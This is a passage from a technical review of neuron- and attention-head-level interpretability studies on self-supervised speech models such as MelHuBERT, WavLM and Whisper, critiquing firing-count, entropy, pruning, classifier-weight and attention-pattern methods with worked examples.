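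Probing produces similar results for phones. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained probes on versions of HuBERT saved at different points in its training. Pitch was readable from the earliest versions, whereas phone identity became readable during training and settled in the upper-middle layers. So the network probably learned the phone patterns in layer 8, while pitch is already easy to extract from the input.

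Lin and colleagues found similar results for MelHuBERT, HuBERT and WavLM, but wav2vec 2.0 scored particularly low on gender and pitch. Further training on phone recognition barely changed MelHuBERT's phone clusters, which suggests that training on audio alone had already produced them. Further training on speaker identification made the gender and pitch clusters much tighter.

The neurons for gender and pitch also overlapped more than those for other pairs of properties. Lin and colleagues attributed this to the correlation between the two, since women's voices are higher on average. In WavLM, too, the axis of variation that correlates best with pitch is also the one that correlates best with gender, according to *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026). A "female" neuron may therefore be a high-pitch neuron. Comparing men and women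 whose voices have the same pitch could test this.

### Erasing and pruning property neurons

Firing counts show only which neurons are selective. To test whether gender neurons are also necessary, Lin and colleagues trained MelHuBERT further to identify speakers, then set the gender neurons' value vectors to zero. A neuron erased this way adds nothing to the frame's vector, however strongly it fires. The table gives the rise in identification errors, in percentage points.

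| Neurons erased | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Male | +22.43 | +2.24 |
| Female | +4.1 | +18.58 |

Erasing each set of neurons mainly hurt the matching group, and erasing the male neurons hurt it ten times as much as the other group. Lin and colleagues didn't compare this with erasing random neurons, but a random set would be unlikely to hurt one group so much more than the other. This is good evidence that each set, as a whole, is specialised. However, training on speakers had made the network's gender clusters tighter, and gender is a property outside language. Lin and colleagues didn't run the equivalent test for phones, which would be to erase the vowel neurons and count errors on vowels.

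For phones, their evidence comes from pruning, which means deleting neurons to make a network smaller. The usual method deletes the neurons with the smallest weights. They compared this with keeping the property neurons and deleting the rest. In both cases they deleted about 80 per cent of MelHuBERT's neurons, then trained the remaining network on 960 hours of speech. The networks that kept their property neurons were better at recognising phones, identifying speakers and reconstructing pitch. Keeping phone neurons also helped a network trained for phone recognition when they shrank it in stages to about 5 per cent of its neurons.

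So firing counts are a better guide than weight size to which neurons are worth keeping. But pruning with retraining is weak evidence about where the original network stored its information, because the remaining neurons can learn to replace the function of the deleted ones.

### Neurons for unlabelled clusters

In a follow-up, *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the phone and gender labels with automatically found clusters. They sorted frames into three clusters using the frames' vectors in MelHuBERT's ninth layer. One cluster contained mostly vowels, another vowels and voiced consonants, and the third mostly voiced and unvoiced consonants. They also sorted recordings into two clusters by i-vector, a summary of a voice that needs no speaker labels. One was 97 per cent male and the other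 90 per cent female. They then looked for neurons that fired more often than chance in only one cluster.

They deleted all other neurons in one step, leaving an average of 867 neurons per layer in MelHuBERT and 780 in wav2vec 2.0. These "cluster neurons" made up more than a quarter of each network. For comparison, they pruned the same networks to the same size twice more, once by weight and once keeping the labelled property neurons.

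| | Speaker accuracy, MelHuBERT | Speaker accuracy, wav2vec 2.0 | Phone error, MelHuBERT | Phone error, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 63.96% | 75.18% | 8.17% | 5.74% |
| Pruned by weight size | 54.08% | 63.42% | 9.11% | 11.17% |
| Cluster neurons kept | 62.96% | 70.67% | 9.11% | 11.26% |
| Property neurons kept | 58.27% | 66.05% | 9.00% | 9.70% |

For speaker identification, it matters a lot which neurons are kept during pruning. Keeping the cluster neurons recovered nine-tenths of the accuracy that MelHuBERT lost when pruned by weight.

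The phone errors are more directly relevant to language. In MelHuBERT they rose by less than one percentage point when over 70 per cent of the neurons were removed, whichever rule decided which neurons to keep. Either many different subsets of neurons carry enough information about phones, or most of that information bypasses the feed-forward neurons, since each frame's vector also passes directly from block to block. Under either explanation, MelHuBERT is unlikely to depend on a small set of phone neurons. In wav2vec 2.0 the errors nearly doubled, and keeping the labelled property neurons reversed about a quarter of the increase, so the choice of neurons did matter for phones in that model.

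The advantage of keeping cluster neurons mostly disappeared when Lin, Cheng and colleagues pruned more gradually, down to 512 neurons per layer, with training between the steps. MelHuBERT's speaker accuracy was then 51.04 per cent with pruning by weight and 52.66 per cent with cluster neurons kept. When they protected only the sound clusters' neurons or only the voice clusters', accuracy was lower than with pruning by weight. They report one figure per condition, so it's hard to know how many of these small differences would recur in a second run. After one-step pruning with cluster neurons kept, MelHuBERT recognised the intent of spoken commands 82.64 per cent of the time, up from 72.24 per cent unpruned. They suspect that the full network had overfitted slightly, so pruning can apparently change a score for reasons that have little to do with where information is stored.

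### Why more classes leave fewer neurons

Lin, Cheng and colleagues used so few clusters because the method finds few neurons when there are many. To count as a male-voice neuron, a neuron must fire above chance for male voices in every sound cluster, so each extra cluster can rule out more neurons. Suppose a neuron passes in any given cluster with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Of 3,072 neurons, about 0.9³ × 3,072 ≈ 2,240 would pass in all three clusters, but only 0.9³⁹ × 3,072 ≈ 50 would pass in 39, and probably none in 100. In the real network, too, few voice neurons remained outside the first and last layers when there were many sound clusters.

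Removing shared neurons causes a second loss, because a neuron is more likely to appear on several lists when there are more classes. This makes the procedure unsuitable for properties with thousands of values, such as which word someone is saying. Distinguishing singular from plural would be easier in this respect, because there are only two classes.

It isn't obvious that a neuron should have to pass in every sound cluster. Lin, Cheng and colleagues tried three other definitions, such as accepting a neuron that passed in at least one cluster. Speaker accuracy after gradual pruning dropped by 0.8 to 2.2 points, but the definitions produced sets of very different sizes. The number of "voice neurons" in a layer therefore depends heavily on the definition, even where the choice of definition has little effect on the network's performance.

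### What the subtraction does to partly selective neurons

Step 4 of the original procedure is all-or-nothing, so it treats partly selective neurons oddly. Here are three invented neurons that all fire below the 1 per cent threshold for every unvoiced consonant.

| Neuron | Firing rate for vowels | Firing rate for voiced consonants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all 15 | 1.1% for all 15 | discarded |
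| B | 1.1% for 12, 0.9% for 3 | 0.9% for all 15 | vowel neuron |
| C | 5% for all 15 | 5% for 11, 0.9% for 4 | vowel neuron |

The procedure drops neuron A because it is on both lists, even though it fires eighteen times as often for vowels as for voiced consonants. It keeps neuron B, which barely distinguishes the two groups. It also keeps neuron C, which responds to most voiced consonants exactly as it does to vowels, because C is one consonant short of the 12 needed for the second list. A neuron that responds only to [s] would not appear, because a neuron must respond to 80 per cent of the unvoiced group to be listed. Lin and colleagues also ran a version that treats each phone as its own group, which could find such a neuron.

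One cannot use property neurons to estimate how specialised a layer is, because the procedure keeps only neurons that belong to exactly one group. A layer in which most neurons respond to several groups would still yield a set of vowel neurons. To measure how much the groups share neurons, researchers would have to publish the full table of firing rates or a graded score for each neuron.

### Entropy as a graded measure

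The most common graded score comes from text models. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced it to find neurons that respond to one language, such as Chinese or French. Let P_c be the neuron's firing rate for class c. Dividing each rate by the sum of all the rates gives shares p_c that add up to one, and the score is their entropy:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

A neuron that fires equally often for every class has the highest possible entropy, and one that fires for a single class has an entropy of zero. For example, suppose a neuron fires at rates of 0.20, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 for four classes. The shares are about 0.87, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so H ≈ 0.53 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms), compared with a maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the three low rates rise to 0.011, the entropy rises only to 0.56, but under the rule that Lin and colleagues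 use, the same change would put the neuron on four lists instead of one.

Entropy depends only on the ratios between the firing rates, so a neuron with rates of 0.002, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0001 also scores 0.53, although it hardly ever fires. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that nearly inactive neurons can trivially score low, which is why these methods add a minimum firing rate. Tang and colleagues keep the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, and require a firing rate in the top 5 per cent of all rates for at least one language. In their largest model, this meant firing on more than 51.5 per cent of the tokens in that language.

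Entropy also misses neurons that mark a class by not firing. If a neuron's firing rates for four classes are 0.01, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, silence is a good sign of the first class, but the entropy is 1.16, not far below the maximum.

*Neural FOXP2* (2026) notes that the definition of firing also matters. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as firing whenever its value is above zero, so a neuron with a value of 0.01 throughout every [m] and 3 throughout every [s] fires equally for both. Under the top-1-per-cent rule, it would probably fire only for [s].

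Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared several selection rules by switching off the neurons each one chose. The classes were emotions, and entropy often failed to find neurons whose loss hurt mainly the intended one. Two rules that use the firing rates themselves rather than their ratios did better. One subtracts a neuron's average rate over all classes from its rate for a given class, and the other subtracts its second-highest rate from its highest. In the example above, the second rule gives 0.19 for the active neuron and 0.0019 for the nearly silent one.

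Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, applied entropy to a transformer trained without labels on general audio, which has 36,864 hidden neurons, the same number as the base speech models. They counted a neuron as firing for a clip if its value was above zero, and tested eight collections of speech, music and everyday sounds. They found neurons for nearly every class, about 102 per class on average. A network of the same design trained on labelled sounds had about 55 per class on average, and none for some classes.

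Finding such neurons shows little by itself, because every network has a 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy (here about 370), even if it is untrained and none of its neurons is very selective. The comparison between the two networks is more informative, and so is the overlap between neurons chosen on different recordings. The neurons chosen for women's voices in one collection overlapped mainly with those chosen for women's voices in another, and the same held for men's voices. But neurons for "cough" overlapped more with the other collection's neurons for "dog" than with its neurons for "coughing". Kawamura and colleagues suggest that some coughs sound like barks. In speech studies too, a neuron that seems to represent a category may be responding to a sound that the category usually has.

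When Kawamura and colleagues switched off the 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz, recognition of country and pop improved. Switching off 26 random neurons changed nothing. So the selected neurons affected the output, but not in the way a "classical and jazz" label would predict.

### Listening to Whisper's neurons

Another method starts from the neuron and looks for the sounds that activate it most. Reid (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, ran 10,000 two-second clips through Whisper's smallest version and listened to the moments when each neuron was most active. She published labels for the first 50 neurons in the third of the encoder's four blocks. Of these, 37 have a speech label, such as "m", "w" or "th", 3 respond to noise or to a microphone switching on, and 10 have no label. Several labels repeat. Three neurons are labelled "w", so switching off one of them might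 have no effect, as with the two [s] neurons in the invented layer described earlier.

Reid's method uses a neuron's strongest inputs to estimate how likely a sound is to be "m" when the neuron is very active, whereas Lin and colleagues count firings to calculate how likely the neuron is to fire when the sound is [m]. A neuron's ten strongest clips can all be "m" even if it does not fire for most instances of "m".

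Looking only at the strongest inputs also misses moderate activity. When Reid listened to clips at lower levels of activation, she found that neuron 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j", and neuron 3 to a hard "c" and to "g". She calls these neurons polysemantic, though the sounds in each set are closely related. Hard "c" and "g" differ only in voicing, so neuron 3 may well respond to the closure at the back of the mouth that both sounds share. Sadov (2024) repeated the test on neuron 1 in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* and also thought it might respond to a single sound. To him, the sounds that activated it less strongly all resembled "j", so the level of activation might reflect the network's confidence that the sound is a "j".

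Sadov was more troubled by negative values. If a neuron's value measures how much "m" there is, the most negative values should coincide with sounds that are nothing like "m". But for neuron 0, they coincided with "m" as well. In neuron 1, he saw positive peaks with a negative dip just before and after each.

The shape of GELU may explain both observations. Its output is x times the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, where x measures how well the frame matches the neuron's key. The output is close to zero for very negative x, falls to its minimum of −0.17 at x ≈ −0.75, and then rises. The most negative outputs therefore come from frames that fall slightly short of a match, while a sound completely unlike "m" gives a value close to zero. As a recording moves into a matching sound and out again, x rises and falls, and the output passes through the dip both times. Sadov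 reports values between −0.17 and −0.15 on either side of strong peaks, as expected if GELU's shape causes the dips. The dips therefore need not mean that the neuron encodes several things.

In the first block of Whisper's decoder, which writes the text, Reid also found neurons that responded most strongly to clips involving food ("cheese", "for lunch"), numbers ("the 8th", "of 16th") or verbs of movement ("or throw", "swept the"). Of the neurons in this group of studies, these come closest to representing word meaning, but the evidence for each is only about ten clips. Reid notes that the "number" neuron favours numbers ending in "th", and one of its clips has the transcript "Amen Perth", so it may respond to those letters rather than to numbers.

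### One coordinate in WavLM

The boldest claim for a single unit comes from Sivalingam and Thayasivam (2025), in *Dimension 414 and Minimal Embedding Dimensions for Phonetic Feature Encoding in WavLM*. They trained 39 small classifiers to detect voicing, frication (the hiss in [s] or [f]) and nasality, one for each property in each of 13 layers. They then scored every coordinate by its contribution to the classifier's output F, using a method called integrated gradients. With zero as the starting point, the score of coordinate i is

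xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(αx) dα,

which is the coordinate's value times the average slope of F along the straight line from zero to x. Coordinate 414 came first in 38 of the 39 classifiers and second in the other.

Coordinate 414 is one of the 768 numbers in the vectors between blocks, not a hidden-layer neuron, so there is no special reason to expect it to stand for one property. The 13 layers are also not independent confirmations, because each block adds to the vector it receives, and a large value in one coordinate can persist from layer to layer.

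The score could also be high for a coordinate that carries no phonetic information. Sivalingam and Thayasivam average the scores over all test frames, which for a linear classifier gives the coordinate's weight times its mean value. A coordinate that stays close to 10 for every phone would score highly even with a modest weight, although the classifier's constant term can cancel it out. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) describes such coordinates in text models. These few "rogue dimensions" have means far from zero and high variance, and they dominate measures of similarity between vectors until one rescales every coordinate to the same mean and spread. Sivalingam and Thayasivam do not report the typical size of coordinate 414. Rescaling the coordinates before training the classifiers would be a simple check for this problem.

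They do offer some evidence that the coordinate varies with the sound. In some layers it correlates strongly with acoustic measures of vocal tract resonances. But they computed these correlations on averages over whole utterances, so the correlations may reflect differences between speakers' voices rather than between phones. They also found that a classifier worked nearly as well with only its highest-scoring coordinates. For that test they masked the classifier's input and left WavLM unchanged, so the test doesn't show whether WavLM depends on coordinate 414.

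## Ranking neurons by a classifier's weights

Firing counts score each neuron separately. Researchers can instead train one classifier on all the neurons together and rank the neurons by their weights. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) introduced this method for text models. Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali applied it to speech in *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?* (2021; published in *Computer Speech and Language* in 2023), looking for neurons that carry the speaker's gender, the speaker's identity, the language, the dialect or the recording channel (satellite, archived video or telephone). None of these properties is grammatical. Language and dialect come closest, but a classifier may tell two languages apart by their sounds alone.

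### From recordings to a ranked list

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run each recording through the network and average every neuron's value over all frames.
2. Join the averages from all layers into one long vector. A transformer with 12 layers of 768 numbers gives 9,216.
3. Train a logistic regression to predict the property from this vector.
4. For each class, sort the neurons by the absolute size of their weights, then merge the lists.
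5. Retrain the classifier on the top 1 per cent of neurons, then the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50 and 75 per cent, until its accuracy is within about one percentage point of the full network's.

Chowdhury and colleagues call the result a minimal neuron set. In the transformers, their "neurons" are coordinates of the vectors passed between blocks, not hidden-layer neurons.

The classifier in step 3 minimises the elastic-net loss

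L(θ) = H(θ) + λ₁ Σ|θᵢ| + λ₂ Σθᵢ².

Here θᵢ is the weight of neuron *i*, and H is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the classifier predicts the labels. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of two penalties on large weights. These penalties affect repeated neurons differently. Suppose three neurons always have identical values, and the classifier needs a total weight of 3 on them.

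| Weights | Σ\|θᵢ\| | Σθᵢ² |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both rows make the same predictions. The squared penalty (L2) is lower when the weight is spread evenly. The absolute penalty (L1) is the same for both rows, but if the first neuron's values were 10 per cent larger, a weight of 2.73 on it alone would give the same predictions, and L1 would be lowest with the other two weights at zero. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends L1 for finding focused neurons and L2 for finding groups.

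With either penalty, a neuron's rank can misrepresent how informative it is. Under L1, two of the three neurons rank at the bottom, although they are practically as informative as the one at the top. Under L2, all three could rank below a less informative neuron that keeps its whole weight because it has no copies.

Chowdhury and colleagues set the penalties to 0 or to 0.00001 and saw no notable difference in which neurons ranked highest. Their ranking is therefore close to that of a plain logistic regression. Such a classifier, trained by gradient descent from small starting weights, gives identical neurons nearly identical weights, much as an L2 penalty would.

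### How large the sets were

The study covers four networks. Two are convolutional networks with 11,100 neurons each, one trained to identify Arabic dialects and the other to recognise 1,211 speakers. The other two are self-supervised Mockingjay transformers, one with 3 layers and one with 12, which learn by reconstructing hidden stretches of audio. The table gives the size of each minimal set as a share of the network.

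| Property (number of classes) | Dialect network | Speaker network | 3-layer transformer | 12-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 5% | 50% | 15% | 10% |
| Channel (3) | 10% | 1% | 20% | 10% |
| Dialect (5) | 25% | 5% | 50% | 15% |
| Language (7) | 20% | 10% | 75% | 50% |

Chowdhury and colleagues write in their introduction that simple properties such as gender need about 1–5 per cent of neurons, but only the dialect network needs so few for gender. They conclude that complex properties need more neurons than simple ones. Three of the networks roughly fit this pattern, but the speaker network contradicts it, needing half its neurons for gender and only 5 per cent for dialect.

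The dialect set is small because the speaker network identifies dialects poorly even with all its neurons, so a few neurons are enough to match its accuracy. The full network is right only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for always guessing the most common dialect. Only the network trained on dialects does appreciably better, at 56 per cent. The test was also hard, because the dialect probe was trained on recordings from satellite broadcasts and tested on recordings from higher-quality video.

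The number of classes may also matter. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) found that image classifiers needed a larger share of a layer for tasks with about 100 classes than for tasks with 10 or 37.

For voice identity, Chowdhury and colleagues compared pairs of recordings and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system wrongly accepts different speakers as often as it wrongly rejects the same one. Only the speaker network did well, and only in its last layers. On English recordings, the error rate was 6.81 per cent with the full last layer, 6.96 with the top-ranked 75 per cent of its neurons, 6.96 with a random 75 per cent and 7.05 with the lowest-ranked 75 per cent. They take the first two figures to mean that the whole layer is relevant to the task. Any two sets that each contain three-quarters of a layer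 share at least two-thirds of their neurons, so comparing the three subsets could hardly have shown a difference.

Some neurons appeared in the sets for several properties. In the speaker network, about 40 per cent of the voice-identity neurons were also gender neurons. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to the training task, since gender helps to tell speakers apart. But the minimal gender set in that network contains half of all neurons, so if they measured the overlap with that set, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 50 per cent.

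### A small set can come from a repeated code

A small minimal set does not show that the property is localised. Any one of the three identical neurons is sufficient, so the minimal set has one member, but none is necessary. Similarly, the minimal set for a layer of 100 identical neurons would be 1 per cent of the layer, the same as if a single neuron carried the property and the other 99 were irrelevant.

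Chowdhury and colleagues took their notion of redundancy from *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), which extracts one minimal set of neurons and counts all others as "redundant or irrelevant". The distinction matters for localisation, because a property is localised if the remaining neurons are irrelevant but repeated across the network if they are redundant.

Testing random sets of neurons of the same size can distinguish the two cases. A randomly picked neuron succeeds one time in 100 in the layer with one informative neuron, but every time in the layer of copies. Chowdhury and colleagues made this comparison, retraining the classifier each time.

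| Property and network | Set size | All neurons | Top-ranked set | Random set | Most common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, dialect network | 5% | 98.20% | 98.68% | 94.65% | 56.70% |
| Gender, 12-layer transformer | 10% | 98.14% | 98.14% | 87.99% | 56.70% |
| Channel, speaker network | 1% | 85.51% | 85.04% | 75.85% | 32.12% |
| Language, dialect network | 20% | 86.00% | 85.30% | 82.46% | 14.96% |
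| Dialect, dialect network | 25% | 55.63% | 55.43% | 50.32% | 23.06% |

A random 5 per cent of the dialect network's neurons recovers about nine-tenths of the full network's gain in predicting the speaker's gender. For dialect, a random quarter recovers 84 per cent of the gain, though Chowdhury and colleagues describe dialect as not redundant because it misses their threshold. The ranking finds better neurons than random selection does, most clearly for gender in the 12-layer transformer, but plenty of information lies outside the top-ranked sets.

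Random sets could also do well without any copies, if every neuron contributed a little independent evidence. A rough calculation makes this unlikely for gender. If all neurons in the dialect network carried equal evidence with independent noise, the total evidence would grow with the square root of the number of neurons. Given the full network's score of 98 per cent, a random 5 per cent of neurons would then score about 68 per cent, but they actually score almost 95. The full network's evidence may be stronger than its score suggests, because its few errors may have other causes, such as wrong labels. But it would have to be several times stronger to explain the gap, so many of the neurons probably repeat one another.

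Image networks behave similarly. In one network that Nanda and colleagues tested, a classifier trained on a random fifth of the neurons in the last hidden layer came within 5 per cent of the accuracy of one trained on the whole layer. Different random selections gave almost the same results, so the redundant information was spread throughout the layer.

The top-ranked neurons also may not be where the network first computed a property. In the 12-layer transformer, 94 per cent of the gender set lies in the last four layers, and Chowdhury and colleagues describe the important neurons for most properties as localised in the upper layers. But they also found that the lower layers contain enough information to classify gender. Signals persist from block to block, so the weights show only which copies were most useful to the classifier.

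A more direct test would remove the minimal set and retrain the classifier on the remaining neurons. If accuracy stayed high, the property would not be localised in that set. The published tables don't include this comparison. However, Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ran an equivalent test on directions in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting the direction a probe had found, he trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. The new probe can succeed because it reads another copy of the same information.

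### Separating the neurons from the classifier

A classifier with enough capacity can learn a task that has little to do with what the network represents. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in a vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained probes to predict it from a text network's vectors. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task its "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity of a neuron.

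| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the second can memorise almost anything. This favours linear probes, such as the one Chowdhury and colleagues used.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. A text network's vectors identify the word fairly well, and a probe that can identify the word has most of what it needs to predict the random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the vectors, and reports that this works without the careful probe tuning that control tasks require.

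Chowdhury and colleagues also ran a control task, but it is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's because it gave random labels to whole recordings. Words in Hewitt and Liang's test data have usually occurred in the training data, so memorising their tags helps. A new recording has no label to remember, so a low control score was almost guaranteed. Even so, some scores are oddly low. The reported selectivity for gender in the 12-layer transformer implies a control accuracy of 26 per cent, when guessing between two labels should give about 50. The gender data protect better against memorising than the control task does, because no speaker appears in both the training and the test recordings.

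Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that researchers usually rank neurons with a probe and then judge the ranking by the same probe's accuracy, which confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking. To separate the two, they paired each of two probes with rankings from several sources, including random and reversed ones. They tested 13 morphological attributes, such as tense and number, in nine languages and three layers of a multilingual text model. In about half of the 156 cases, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the other probe's ranking than with its own.

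One of Chowdhury and colleagues' own checks has this weakness. They kept the top, bottom or a random 20 per cent of neurons, set the rest to zero and scored the result with the same classifier that had ranked them. For gender in the dialect network, the top neurons scored 98 per cent, the random ones also 98 and the bottom ones 53. But the bottom neurons have the smallest weights in that classifier, so it would do badly with them however informative they were.

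Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the text model uses the neurons that a ranking selects. They shifted the selected neurons towards their averages for a different value, such as plural instead of singular, and counted how often the model then produced the right word in the wrong form. For number in Spanish, in the top layer, shifting 150 neurons chosen by the classifier's ranking did this for 23 per cent of predictions. Shifting 80 neurons ranked by the difference between class averages, without a classifier, did it for 40 per cent. The simpler ranking also did better in most other cases. A large weight is therefore an imperfect guide to what a model uses, and Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't test whether the model uses the neurons it selects.

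### Weights compared with firing counts

Ranking by class averages scores each neuron on its own, as firing counts do, so identical neurons always get identical scores. A classifier's weight for a neuron depends on which other neurons are available, so ranking by weights can put very different neurons at the top. In the invented four-neuron layer from earlier, subtracting neuron 4 from neuron 3 identifies vowels, although neuron 4 tracks only loudness. A classifier for vowels would give the two neurons weights of similar size and opposite sign, so neuron 4 would rank near the top. By firing counts, neuron 4 would not be a vowel neuron, because it is active for half of the vowel frames and half of the consonant frames.

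The two methods also suit different properties. Averaging over a recording works for gender or channel, which stay the same throughout, but not for phones, which change within it. Lin and colleagues could study phones because they counted frame by frame.

Fan and colleagues measured how well such lists agree for parts of speech in a text model. They divided the number of neurons that two lists share by the number that appear on at least one of them. The elastic-net list had an average overlap of 0.26 with the lists from other methods. The average was 0.16 for a method that counts activations above a threshold and 0.02 for random lists. For two lists of 50 neurons, an overlap of 0.26 means about 20 in common. Two careful studies that use different methods could therefore name mostly different neurons for the same property in the same model.

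## What attention heads attend to

Attention heads look easier to interpret than neurons, because each head computes how much each frame draws on the others. For a recording of T frames, these weights *a*ᵢⱼ form a T × T matrix, in which row *i* shows how much frame *i* draws on each frame, including itself. It is easy to plot this matrix and look for a pattern, but harder to work out from the pattern what the head contributes.

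### Diagonal, vertical and global patterns

Suppose a recording of the word "see" lasts four frames, two of [s] and two of the vowel [i]. The table shows four invented heads. Each cell gives one row of a head's matrix, which holds the weights on frames 1 to 4.

| Receiving frame | Diagonal | Block-diagonal | Vertical | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, [s] | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
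| 2, [s] | 0, 1, 0, 0 | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 3, [i] | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 4, [i] | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

In the diagonal head, each frame takes information only from itself. The block-diagonal head averages the frames within each phone. The vertical head copies frame 1 to every frame, so all the weight is in one column. The global head averages all the frames in the word.

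Yang, Liu and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, defined a score for each of the three main patterns. Here H is entropy, the measure of spread that other researchers apply to firing rates:

globalness G = (1/T) Σᵢ H(row *i*)

verticality V = −H(average of all rows)

diagonality D = −(1/T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |*i* − *j*| *a*ᵢⱼ

G is high when each frame spreads its attention widely. V is high when all frames attend to the same few frames, and D falls as attention weight moves away from the diagonal. The invented heads score as follows.

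| | Diagonal | Block-diagonal | Vertical | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 |
| V | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |
| D | 0 | −0.13 | −0.38 | −0.31 |

The three scores have different scales, so Yang and colleagues ranked all heads on each score and gave each head the type for which it ranked highest. Even a head with no clear pattern therefore gets a type.

Three 12-layer Mockingjay models were trained to reconstruct hidden stretches of at least 3, 6 and 9 frames respectively. The model trained on the shortest stretches had the most diagonal heads, and models trained on longer stretches had more global heads. None of the sharply focused diagonal heads attended to the current frame. They attended to frames slightly before or after it, and further away in models trained on longer stretches. That makes sense for this training task, since a hidden frame contains nothing useful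 and the nearest intact sound lies beyond the gap.

### Removing heads by type

To find out which types of head matter, Yang and colleagues set the attention weights of more and more heads to zero, starting with the most global, most vertical or most diagonal. They then tested how well the network's output could be used to reconstruct the spectrogram, classify phones and recognise speakers.

Diagonal heads mattered most, and removing the top 24 clearly hurt all three tasks. Vertical heads mattered more than global heads, because speaker recognition accuracy fell faster without them. Removing global or vertical heads improved phone classification, perhaps because vertical heads mix in sound from distant phones regardless of the current one. When Yang and colleagues removed diagonal heads, phone accuracy fell sharply, then rose after the first 24, once they reached heads that were more vertical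 or global than diagonal. They could remove more than half of all heads without a loss in performance.

This order of importance depends on the tasks. A phone lasts a few frames, so a classifier gains most from the neighbouring frames, and none of the three tasks depends on a relation between words. A head that carried a subject's grammatical number to a verb fifty frames later would get a low diagonality score. Removing that head might improve phone classification but ruin the model's handling of subject-verb agreement.

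HuBERT-type models also favour nearby frames. In *Compressing Transformer-Based Self-Supervised Models for Speech Processing*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed heads from MelHuBERT in stages and trained the network between stages. The remaining heads became more diagonal. The team also replaced the most diagonal heads with convolutions over 21 frames, which apply the same weights whatever the sound is. Phone recognition was about as good as after ordinary head pruning, so those heads probably did little that required comparing one frame's content with another's.

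Their figure for the intact model is weaker evidence. The model's heads averaged about 0.64 on a different diagonality scale, where 1 is a perfect diagonal. They call this high, but a head that spreads its attention evenly over a long recording would score about 0.56.

### Heads that favour particular phones

A diagonal head's pattern depends on position. Vertical and global heads could instead select frames by sound. To test this, Yang and colleagues computed a "phoneme relation map" for each head:

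P(m, n) = (attention from phone m to phone n − expected attention) / expected attention.

The expected value reflects how often the two phones occur together in the recordings. A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of 1 means twice the expected attention. One head favoured [s], [sh], [ch] and [j], and another avoided [s] and [sh]. Some heads attended to silence, and some to other frames of the same phone. Vertical heads tended to favour or avoid the same phones regardless of which phone was receiving the information.

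Some block-diagonal heads also followed phone boundaries. Yang and colleagues picked one such head by eye from each model and used its rows to divide recordings into phones. These heads scored between 78.2 and 80.0 on segmentation (maximum 100), a modest gain over the 76.7 for standard acoustic measurements.

In *Self-Attentional Acoustic Models*, Sperber, Niehues and colleagues (2018) labelled all eight heads in the first layer of a speech recogniser. Their network combined self-attention with recurrent layers, which process frames in order. They averaged each column of the attention matrix to find how much attention each frame received, then correlated this with the phones. The entropy in the table measures how widely a head's correlations spread over different phones.

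| Head | Sounds with the highest correlations | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [s], [th], [z] | 3.7 |
| 2 | silence | 1.9 |
| 3 | vowels and glide of "you"; [b], [g], [d]; nasals | 3.6 |
| 4 | "a"-like vowels, [l] | 3.2 |
| 5 | [r], [zh] | 3.5 |
| 6 | [zh], [z], [s]; vowels and glide of "you" | 3.2 |
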